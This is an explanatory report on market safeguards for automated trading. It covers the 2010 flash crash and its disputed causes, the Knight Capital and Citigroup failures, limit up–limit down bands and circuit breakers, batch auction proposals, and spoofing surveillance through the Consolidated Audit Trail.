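The shares themselves traded on many competing exchanges, with no pause that applied to all of them. The New York Stock Exchange could switch a falling share from automatic trading to a slower manual auction, but only on its own market. It did so for Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, for Accenture at 2:46:10 and for 3M at 2:50:36. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, pointed out that these shares kept falling because orders moved to other venues that may have had fewer buyers.

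Many of the firms that normally stood ready to buy had their own circuit breakers, which stopped their programs when prices moved too far so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation. These people were on the loop, and they had good reason to check whether the price data was wrong and whether the exchanges might later cancel some trades, leaving a firm with shares it had meant to sell. Some also feared a catastrophe they had not heard about yet, because prices were falling in so many markets at once. Some firms returned to manual trading but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

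Sell orders kept coming while these people were thinking, including stop orders from private investors that the fall had triggered. In some shares, the only buy orders left were stub quotes, which market makers post at absurd prices to meet a formal duty to quote. According to Aldrich and colleagues, Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. Each firm that paused protected itself, but together the pauses removed the buyers that everyone else needed.

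By about 3:00 firms had checked their systems and most prices were back to normal. Over 98 percent of the shares traded after 2:40 had sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at prices at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges canceled those trades that evening, which undid part of the harm, but someone who had sold at 55 percent below the 2:40 price was still bound by the sale.

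### The dispute over causes

The staffs published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reported that the findings were 151 pages long and that the SEC had analyzed trades in 19 billion shares and the best quotes for more than 7,800 securities on every exchange for each millisecond of the day. The final report took almost five months and treated the fund's sale as the trigger.

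CME Group objected at once in a response quoted by the blog post *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010). It described the sale as genuine hedging by an investor with a $75 billion portfolio and denied that the E-mini had caused the crash. CME Group had an interest in defending its own market. Hedging is still a legitimate reason to sell, though a legitimate sale can overwhelm a thin market.

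The staffs' figures partly support blaming the fund's sale. From 2:32 to 2:45, fundamental sellers, the staffs' term for sellers changing their positions for longer than a few moments, sold over 80,000 E-minis net. Fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. Without the fund's 35,000, the sellers would have offered about 45,000, fewer than the buyers bought. But some of those buyers probably bought only because the price had fallen, and more than half of the selling came from sellers other than the fund.

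Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never sold directly into waiting buy orders. It said the program only offered contracts and waited for buyers, which should push prices down less. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen that contradicts this claim. Using the fund's own records, Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which take the best available price immediately. Nanex also argued that most of the sales came after the low. This matches the staffs' figures, but the first 35,000 contracts, sold before the low, could still have contributed to the fall.

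Suspicion had also fallen on the high-frequency traders. In their first year of work, Kirilenko and colleagues divided the more than 15,000 accounts that traded E-minis on 6 May into six categories. The fast traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the previous three days. Together, they and the slower market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. In a May 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders had contributed to the crash but had not caused it. These traders often took the last contracts available at one price just before the market moved to the next, which made trading costlier for slower firms when buyers were already scarce.

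This study does not independently confirm the staff report, because the report was based partly on an early version of the study. The study was also hard for outsiders to check, because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after the first results appeared. The CFTC did not authorize the revised paper for release until February 2014. According to the paper, the loss of access prevented direct measurement of the cost that fast traders imposed on market makers.

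In 2010 almost nobody was discussing manipulation. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a trade-press article on the final report, quoted an analyst who said there had been none. In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, on American charges of fraud and spoofing (placing orders intending to cancel them). His program kept four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini market, at least three or four price steps above the best offer, and moved them whenever the price moved. The orders looked like heavy selling pressure to other traders but hardly ever led to a trade.

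According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao admitted that his program ran for more than four hours on 6 May 2010 and changed its orders over 81,000 times, while only 81 contracts traded. He also admitted that the orders were worth $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders on the market. The court found that the orders had contributed to the extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

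But Sarao's program withdrew his orders at 2:40, a minute before the steepest fall began, so they could have helped cause the crash only by weakening the market beforehand. Government experts said that large orders far from the current price had a significant effect on later prices. Aldrich and colleagues tested this with the exchange's full order records and found little or no effect. They thought the fund's sale in an unsettled market was enough to explain the crash, and that Sarao could not have foreseen it even if his orders had contributed. They could not see other firms' programs, so they could not rule out that some reacted to his orders.

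Sarao pleaded guilty, so the government never had to prove at trial that his orders helped cause the crash. They probably played only a small part. The evidence best supports the staffs' explanation that a large, badly designed sale hit a market already short of buyers, and fast trading then made the crash worse.

| Step | Date | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary staff findings | 18 May 2010 | 12 days |
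| Final staff report | 30 September 2010 | Almost 5 months |
| CFTC clearance of the revised account study | 21 February 2014 | 3 years 9 months |
| Sarao's arrest | April 2015 | Almost 5 years |
| Sarao's guilty plea | 9 November 2016 | 6½ years |
| Sarao's sentence | 28 January 2020 | Over 9½ years |

The judge sentenced the trader to a year of home detention after he had already spent four months in a London jail, according to Bloomberg News' *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020). The delay in arresting him let him keep spoofing, by his own admission, until April 2015. Regulators began a trial of trading halts for individual shares in June 2010, before they had a full explanation of the crash.

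### Price spikes shorter than a second

The flash crash lasted long enough for people to watch it. Neil Johnson, a physicist at the University of Miami, and his co-authors looked for events too short to watch, and published their results as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013). Their 2012 preprint defines a downward spike as a share price falling at least ten times in a row without rising, by more than 0.8 percent in total, within 1.5 seconds. An upward spike is the same pattern in the opposite direction. The team found 18,520 such events in American shares between 2006 and 2011, more than ten per trading day.

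In the preprint, Johnson and colleagues compared these times with human reactions. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realize that her king is in checkmate, and a typical person needs about a second to notice a danger and act. The sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, in which larger events become rarer at a steady rate. This pattern broke down when the researchers included events shorter than about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes. They concluded that below these times the market enters an "all-machine phase", in which people no longer influence prices.

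They explained this phase with a simple model in which *N* traders each choose between strategies that respond to the last *m* price movements. There are 2^(*m*+1) distinct strategies. When strategies outnumber traders, few traders act alike and their orders mostly cancel, so the typical price swing is no more than about √*N*. Very fast programs have to be simple and use little memory, which makes *m* small. Many traders then share a strategy and buy or sell together, and swings grow in proportion to *N*. With 1,000 traders and *m* = 3, there are 16 strategies, and the paper's formula gives a typical swing of at least 144 units, compared with at most about 32 when strategies outnumber traders.

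The model fits the broad pattern, but price records do not show who traded. Ten falls in a row could come from ten programs reacting to one another or from a single large order. Using the same definition, Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 events from the four most volatile months and traced 68 percent to intermarket sweep orders, which instruct an exchange to trade immediately without looking for better prices elsewhere. The sender must also send orders to match the best price displayed on each other exchange, but American rules did not protect the next-best prices there.

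Suppose exchange A has buy orders for 100 shares at $10.00 and another 100 at each five-cent step below that. Exchange B has 100 at $10.00 and 5,000 at $9.99. A trader with 1,200 shares to sell sends 100 to B, as the rule requires, and 1,100 to A. The price on A drops ten times, to $9.50, while the buy orders for 5,000 shares at $9.99 on B go unfilled. This would count as one of Johnson's events, although it involves only one seller and no interaction between programs. In a real case from October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell $1.89 in under 400 milliseconds, and 57 of the 58 trades carried the sweep-order mark.

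Johnson and colleagues had argued that rules were unlikely to be the cause because upward spikes were about as common as crashes, while a rule such as the limit on short selling affects only falls. That argument does not apply to sweep orders, which can push prices either way. Golub and colleagues found 2,760 upward events and 2,380 downward ones, but they could not classify 28 percent of the events and studied only unusually turbulent months. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared several years and found that liquidity was the dominant factor. This is consistent with a large order running out of buyers but does not show who sent the order.

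The two explanations suggest different remedies. Johnson and colleagues proposed adding traders with opposing strategies just before a spike, while the findings of Golub and colleagues suggest changing the rules for sweep orders. The events in their sample lasted 413 milliseconds on average, so any protection has to be in place before the spike begins.

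## 2010 to 2022: automatic limits and halts in markets

After the flash crash, American regulators introduced automatic limits at brokers and exchanges. From 2011, brokers had to check orders before sending them to an exchange, and from 2013, exchanges refused trades too far from recent prices. The broker rule was already in force when one of the largest brokers lost $460 million because of a program it could not stop in time.

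### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. Its router program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the router failed. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange program for private investors' orders. Its programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From 27 July 2012 Knight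 installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, and a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it. From 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own. It lost about $10 million a minute during the trading.

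A second technician could have prevented this by comparing the servers before 1 August. Staff had another chance that morning, when a Knight system sent 97 emails between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30. The emails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. The account mixed trades from several sources, so they could not tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and fell behind when volume was high. Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working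 correctly, which switched on Power Peg there too.

Someone could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault. If the loss grew evenly, disconnecting it after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million.

### Checks before an order leaves the firm

Knight was subject to the SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have pre-trade controls, which automatically check each order before it reaches the market. These controls must block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, have the wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker chooses the limits, but it must review the controls at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them.

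Suppose a firm has a limit of $2 million, holds positions worth $1.7 million and has $200,000 of orders waiting in the market. A new order for $150,000 would take the total to $2.05 million, so the program rejects it. The check takes a tiny fraction of a second and needs no human attention.

Knight had assigned a $2 million limit to the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. If the positions grew evenly, they passed $2 million within about a second. Knight checked customers' orders before they reached the router, and those orders were fine, but it did not compare the orders entering the router with those leaving it. That comparison would have shown 212 orders turning into millions.

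An earlier failure had given Knight a reason to review all its controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could also send mistaken orders. The SEC criticized it for making only the changes needed to prevent a repeat of that exact problem.

The EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, in force since 3 January 2018, are more detailed. A firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The trader in charge of an algorithm and independent risk staff must monitor it in real time, with alerts no more than five seconds after the event. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated person turns it back on.

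At its average speed, Knight would have made about 7,400 trades in five seconds. A kill function also can't reverse completed trades, and someone has to decide to use it. The limit on repeated executions fits Knight's failure better because it stops the program first, and a person decides afterwards what to do.

### Price bands

Controls at one firm do not protect the market from another firm's mistakes. Knight's trades contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent in 75 stocks. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the trial halts of June 2010, which paused trading in a stock for five minutes after its price had moved 10 percent within five minutes. These halts could take effect only after bad trades had already moved the price.

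The limit up–limit down system replaced them from April 2013 and blocks such trades in advance. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), by the body that runs the system for the exchanges, explains the calculation. The reference price *R* is the average price of trades over the past five minutes. It changes only when the new average is at least 1 percent away from the old one. The band is

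*R* ± *p* × *R*

where *p* is 5 percent for large companies' shares above $3 and 10 percent for most other shares above $3. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and the band for large companies doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day.

A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, a limit state begins, and the share can trade at that price but not below it. Unless buyers take the offers at that price or sellers cancel them within 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses everywhere for five minutes. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, about 43 pauses per trading day. Most limit states end before a person could react. Studies the SEC cited in 2019 found that over 90 percent lasted less than five seconds.

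The reference price is a moving baseline, so a slow enough fall never reaches the band. If a share loses 1 percent a minute, the five-minute average is about 2.5 percent above the current price, and the delay in updating it adds roughly another percentage point. The gap stays below 5 percent, so the share can lose 45 percent in an hour without a pause. This is partly deliberate, because a share may have good reason to fall. A separate market-wide circuit breaker uses a fixed baseline, the previous day's close. It halts all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below that close, halts it again at 13 percent, and ends trading for the day at 20 percent.

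### 24 August 2015

Both mechanisms worked poorly on the morning of Monday 24 August 2015. Worldwide selling had pushed prices down before the market opened. The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies listed there. SPY, a fund that tracks the index, was by then 7.8 percent below Friday's close, but by 9:40 it was back above its opening price.

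The market-wide breaker did not halt trading. According to the SEC research note summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the official index used prices from each share's main exchange, so it used Friday's price for shares that had not yet opened there. The index never showed a fall of more than 5.2 percent. The breaker would probably have halted trading if the index had been up to date.

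The price bands, in contrast, triggered 1,278 halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange. Traders value such a fund by the shares it holds, and many of those shares had not started trading.

It is hard to tell how much harm the halts did, because they fell on funds already in trouble. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, traced the halts to a surge in volume and the withdrawal of traders offering to buy and sell. The best comparison comes from three funds that track the same index. In the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), consultants at Cornerstone Research found that two of the funds had a gap between buying and selling prices about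 six times its usual size. The third, IVV, halted twice, and between the halts its gap rose to more than 250 times the average.

Reopening was the weak point, because a price band can delay a recovery as well as a fall. For example, a fund worth $95 might fall to $70 in the panic, triggering a pause in trading. If the exchange allows it to reopen no more than 5 percent higher, it reopens at $73.50. Buyers then push it to the top of its 5 percent band, at $77.18, and trading pauses again. Getting back to $95 takes four pauses, which together last at least 20 minutes.

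People in the industry gave different explanations. In InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, one critic said five minutes was sometimes too short for the underlying market to settle. Eric Noll, head of the broker Convergex, told an SEC advisory committee that market makers often stayed out of the reopening auctions, according to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*. The Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents fund companies, argued that the halts had worked but the exchanges had not coordinated their reopening rules. ICI had an interest in clearing the funds of blame, but the repeated halts support its point about reopening.

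The SEC (2017) approved a change that keeps trading in a share paused until its main exchange has reopened it, however long that takes. Other venues cannot resume trading until there is a new price band. The exchanges also agreed to extend a reopening auction when necessary and to widen the permitted price range with each extension. In the example above, a single longer auction could reach the $95 price.

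The SEC made the bands permanent in April 2019. The evidence it reviewed in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) was mostly favorable. Exchanges canceled fewer trades than under the earlier circuit breakers, and the SEC's economists found a reduction in extreme, short-lived volatility. Another analysis found more pauses and more canceled trades among smaller companies, though it covered a period when the system often set the opening reference price badly. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Hautsch and Horvath used Nasdaq data and found that pauses helped prices adjust to new information but were followed by higher volatility and wider gaps between buying and selling prices. Pauses seem to be better at preventing absurd trades than at calming traders.

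### China's circuit breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016 and withdrew it a week later. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended trading for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell through both limits. It did so again on 7 January, and the market closed before 10 a.m. after about 14 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening and said that it had produced a magnet effect, in which investors rush to trade before an expected halt and so push the index toward the limit.

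A magnet effect occurs when traders rush to trade before a halt and so push prices towards the level that triggers it. With the Chinese index down 5 percent, a further fall of two percentage points would prevent anyone from selling until the next day. Someone who needed cash that afternoon had a reason to sell at once, even if they thought prices would recover. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model how this rush to sell can make a halt more likely and prices more volatile near the limit.

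Evidence from real markets is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited daily price moves to 7 percent, and found a magnet effect, in which prices sped up as they approached the upper limit. The effect near the lower limit was weak. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit started a five-minute auction. The difference may be because a short auction delays sellers much less than being unable to sell for the rest of the day. The American market-wide circuit breaker halted trading for 15 minutes four times in March 2020, and an industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

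China's case is less clear than the regulator's explanation suggests. The currency was falling that week, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. On 26 January the CSI 300 fell 6 percent with no circuit breaker in force. On 7 January the market's loss grew from 5 to 7 percent very quickly, which does look like investors rushing to sell before trading stopped, but the breaker probably did not cause the whole fall.

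### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

By 2022 large firms had many layers of automatic checks, and a trader's mistake at Citigroup in London tested most of them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a minute-by-minute account.

The trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the units field instead of the dollar field, creating a basket worth $444 billion. The screen had a field for checking the value, but its data feed was down, so it used a price of −1 and showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

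At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest came from soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all with one click. One soft block covered baskets worth more than $100 million, but its warning could not show the value without the data feed. That warning was also at the bottom of the list, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). A last confirmation box did show a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

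| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before cancellation | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard block on value stopped any single order above $2 billion. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth $1.3 billion, so most passed. The London desk had no hard block on the value of a whole basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. New York's block, set at $4 billion, would have canceled the entire basket.

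Another control suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the control's threshold from 5 to 15 percent as a temporary exception during the market turmoil of March 2020, but never reviewed it, and the higher threshold stayed in place. The control suspended only eight orders.

The monitoring teams did no better. Within six seconds of the start, the system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The desk that normally monitored them was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act. As European share prices fell, members of that team called other desks and read the news to find out why. A separate risk team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The risk team sent an email about the incident at 9:31 and followed up four hours later.

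The trader found the mistake at 9:07, about ten minutes after selling began, while checking the firm's positions for another reason. Canceling the order took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. By then a broad index of European shares had fallen about 4 percent, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day and sold about $100 million of shares a minute. This slow pace probably limited the damage more than the human monitoring did.

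Citigroup had received warnings. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody in the region reviewed traders' overrides of soft blocks in the system concerned. In May 2021 a different fault sent about 600 orders a second for one share, over a million in all. Engineers had switched off a redundant check a few months earlier, and a software bug had disabled the check for duplicate orders. The risk teams relied on alerts from that check, so they did not notice the orders. An exchange did, and Citigroup took another 18 minutes to stop them.

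### Slowing the market down

All these safeguards let trading run at full speed until something crosses a limit. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed removing the advantage of speed.

Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. When the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, offers to trade SPY in New York are out of date for a few milliseconds. The firm that made an offer races to cancel it while others race to trade at the old price. If ten firms are equally fast, the firm that made the offer loses nine times out of ten, and it covers these losses by offering everyone slightly worse prices. Budish and his co-authors found that faster trading shortened the typical opportunity to profit from old prices from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, which raised the speed needed to win but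 hardly changed the profit from each opportunity.

They proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. A firm 0.1 milliseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only from news in the last 0.1 milliseconds of each interval, or one time in a thousand. Firms that wanted the same out-of-date offer would have to outbid one another, which would move the price to its new level. For oversight, the strongest point in favor of the proposal is that a firm could spend a millisecond on safety checks and usually lose nothing, whereas in a continuous market that delay may make it lose every race.

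A later study by Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) found that races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume in the shares of large companies on the London Stock Exchange, and estimated that ending them would cut investors' trading costs by 17 percent.

A speed bump is a milder remedy. The American exchange IEX sends orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds and gives the exchange time to update some prices before fast traders can exploit them. Other speed bumps delay only some orders. When the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced one in 2015, researchers found that it helped the fast firms offering prices there but raised trading costs across the whole market. In 2020 the SEC rejected a similar plan from the exchange Cboe EDGA.

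Critics of batch auctions point out that shares trade on many venues. A firm that sells in an auction may have to wait before it knows whether to buy elsewhere, and traders can take their orders to a continuous exchange instead. Taiwan replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading in March 2020. Albert Kyle, who co-wrote *The Flash Crash*, and Jeongmin Lee proposed a different design in 2017, in which orders trade gradually at a chosen rate.

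Batch auctions held every tenth of a second would also do little to help a human watcher, who needs more than twice that long to press a button when a light comes on. Knight's router could have sent its mistaken orders to ten auctions a second for 45 minutes. The auctions would give programs time to check orders, but someone would still have to program those checks.

### The rules in 2026

No major American or European exchange has replaced continuous daytime trading with batch auctions, although some European venues run both. The Market Access Rule, the daytime price bands, the market-wide circuit breaker and the European rules on kill functions and alerts remain in force.

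The newest American rule limits how far share prices can move overnight. ABC News, in *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026), reported that major exchanges were to start overnight trading on the evening of 6 December. In August, the SEC had approved temporary price bands for the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The bands stay fixed all night. The lower limit is 20 percent below the official closing price or the last price at 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper limit is 20 percent above whichever is higher. A share that closed at $100 and fell to $90 by 7:45 p.m. can trade between $72 and $120.

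Trading does not pause automatically when a share reaches an overnight limit, but the share's main exchange can decide to halt it, for example if orders keep arriving outside the band. The share then stays closed for the rest of the overnight session. Keeping it closed avoids a reopening auction with few buyers, which was the problem in August 2015, but the decision to halt depends on someone at the exchange watching the market overnight.

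## 2012 to 2024: trading surveillance and its gaps

Price bands and pre-trade controls check one order or one price at a time. Spoofing, which Navinder Sarao admitted to, gets past them because each order looks acceptable on its own. Suppose buyers are offering $10.00 for a share and sellers are asking $10.02. A trader places an order to buy 1,000 shares at $10.00, then orders to sell 50,000 at $10.04. Other traders see the large supply, expect the price to fall and sell to him at $10.00. He cancels the orders to sell 50,000, then uses large buy orders in the same way to sell his 1,000 shares at $10.02. This earns him $20 in a few seconds, and a program can do it hundreds of times a day.

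Each order has a sensible price and size, and canceling an order is usually legal. Honest market makers cancel most of their orders as prices move. Only the sequence looks suspicious: a large order on one side, a small trade on the other, and a quick cancellation of the large order, repeated many times. Surveillance means searching recorded orders for such sequences, usually after trading ends.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

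This search needs a record of every order, including those that never led to a trade. For decades American regulators asked brokers for trading records on forms called blue sheets, which became electronic in the late 1980s. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the electronic version covers only completed trades, so it leaves out nearly all of a spoofer's orders.

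Some markets kept their own order records, but combining them was slow and prone to error. The SEC proposed a single audit trail on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the flash crash, and adopted the rule in 2012. The exchanges reported that the system was complete in July 2024.

The Consolidated Audit Trail covers American shares and options. Exchanges and brokers report when an order originates and each time someone routes, receives, changes, cancels or executes it. Each firm that handles the order gives it an identifier, and a central program links these identifiers under one number so that an investigator can follow the order from the customer to the exchange. A separate code for each customer connects orders placed through different brokers, although a foreign customer who shows different identity documents to different brokers may receive several codes. The audit trail doesn't cover futures,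 so it would not have recorded Sarao's orders.

To compare events at different firms, investigators also need synchronized clocks. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) describes proposed federal requirements that firms keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of the federal time standard, and clocks used only for manual orders and allocation reports within one second. Firms would check the clocks before the market opens and again during the day. Two clocks within the 50-millisecond limit can still differ by 100 milliseconds, so investigators may not be able to tell which of two events at different firms came first if they happened less than 100 milliseconds apart. The races between fast traders in Chicago and New York take far less time than that. Spoofing on a single exchange is easier to reconstruct, because one clock can time the whole sequence.

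The 2016 plan for the audit trail expected 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the system received about 611 billion events per trading day, or 154 trillion over the year. For a trade on a Monday, firms must report by 8 a.m. on Tuesday, and regulators can examine the raw data by 8 a.m. on Wednesday. Firms have until Thursday morning to correct errors, and regulators receive the corrected and linked data by 8 a.m. on the sixth day after the trade. Regulators can therefore use the audit trail to investigate spoofing, but the data arrives too late for them to interrupt it.

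### Disputes over cost and privacy

The SEC estimated in 2016 that the system would cost $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. After several rounds of cuts, the budget for 2026 is about $156 million.

Some of the cuts let exchanges delete records after three years, and options market makers' quotes after six months. Three years is short for market manipulation cases. Police arrested Sarao, for example, almost five years after the flash crash. An investigation that begins more than three years after the trades may have to rely on whatever records the firms have kept.

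Firms also disagree about who should pay. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* reports that an appeals court struck down the 2023 funding arrangement in July 2025, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. A two-year interim arrangement splits the cost assigned to each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

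The privacy dispute is about how much personal information the database should hold on individual investors. The original plan included names, addresses and social security numbers. The SEC stopped requiring social security numbers in 2020 and the names and addresses of American individuals in 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the personal data already collected. Regulators can still track a customer's trades by the customer's code, but must ask a broker for the name.

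The American Securities Association, a trade group that has led opposition to the data collection, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). A leak of case files at the SEC in July gave the group another argument (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*). Removing names slows investigators somewhat. Removing the customer codes would harm surveillance more, because regulators could miss a spoofer who placed the large orders through one broker and the small ones through another. The New York Stock Exchange told the SEC in 2025 that it needed the codes to carry out its regulatory duties.

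On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it, and to fund it with money from Congress. Firms would still report much the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, expected the transition to last until late 2027.

### From an order to a penalty

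A surveillance program sorts each customer's orders by time. A simple rule might look for a large order on one side of the market, a small trade on the other, and cancellation of the large order within two seconds. Honest traders sometimes do this too. Suppose that market makers cancel this quickly in 30 percent of such cases, because the trade has changed their view of the price, and spoofers in 90 percent. Each quick cancellation is then three times as likely to come from a spoofer, and the program can multiply these factors into a score. If one account in 10,000 is spoofing, the results are:

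| Quick cancellations in a row | Score | Chance that the account is spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 243 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 86% |

An alert after five quick cancellations would be false about 41 times in 42. Waiting for ten makes most alerts correct but gives the spoofer more time. It also misses many spoofers at first, because someone who cancels quickly 90 percent of the time has only a 35 percent chance of doing so ten times in a row. The calculation treats each cancellation as independent, so a market maker whose program always cancels after a trade would soon reach a high score without intending to deceive anyone.

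These rates are invented, and real ones are scarce. The CFTC's *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024), for example, mentions that the bank used three main types of alert to look for spoofing but does not give their false-alarm rates.

A model trained on past cases can replace the fixed rule. It computes a score from features such as an order's size, its distance from the best price and the time before cancellation. It may find combinations that nobody thought to write into a rule, but its known examples of spoofing are cases that someone has already caught.

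An analyst then replays the orders alongside market prices and looks for an innocent explanation, such as news or a change in a hedge. If there is none, investigators still need evidence that the trader meant to cancel the orders from the start, which they may find in messages between traders or in the design of a trading program. A firm's compliance staff can report the trader to a regulator, which may request more records, interview witnesses and bring a case.

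Enforcement can take many years. In September 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million to settle CFTC charges of spoofing and manipulation in precious metals and Treasury futures from 2008 to 2016.

### JPMorgan's missing orders

As part of that settlement, JPMorgan told the CFTC that its systems now monitored trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges. Nine months later, in June 2021, staff connecting a new exchange discovered that much of the data from existing ones had never reached the surveillance systems.

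The CFTC said JPMorgan failed to monitor more than 99 percent of order messages, billions in all, on one American futures exchange from 2014 to 2021. The bank said these came largely from three big algorithmic trading firms that used its access to the exchange. Its surveillance had gaps of varying size on at least 30 trading venues around the world.

In about 2014, JPMorgan began using an outside company's system to monitor futures trading, but it did not set up some of the data feeds to deliver complete records. Every quarter it checked some of its surveillance data for completeness, but it left out feeds that came directly from exchanges because it assumed that an exchange was a "golden source" whose data needed no testing. The exchanges' records may well have been accurate, but some of them did not reach the monitoring system.

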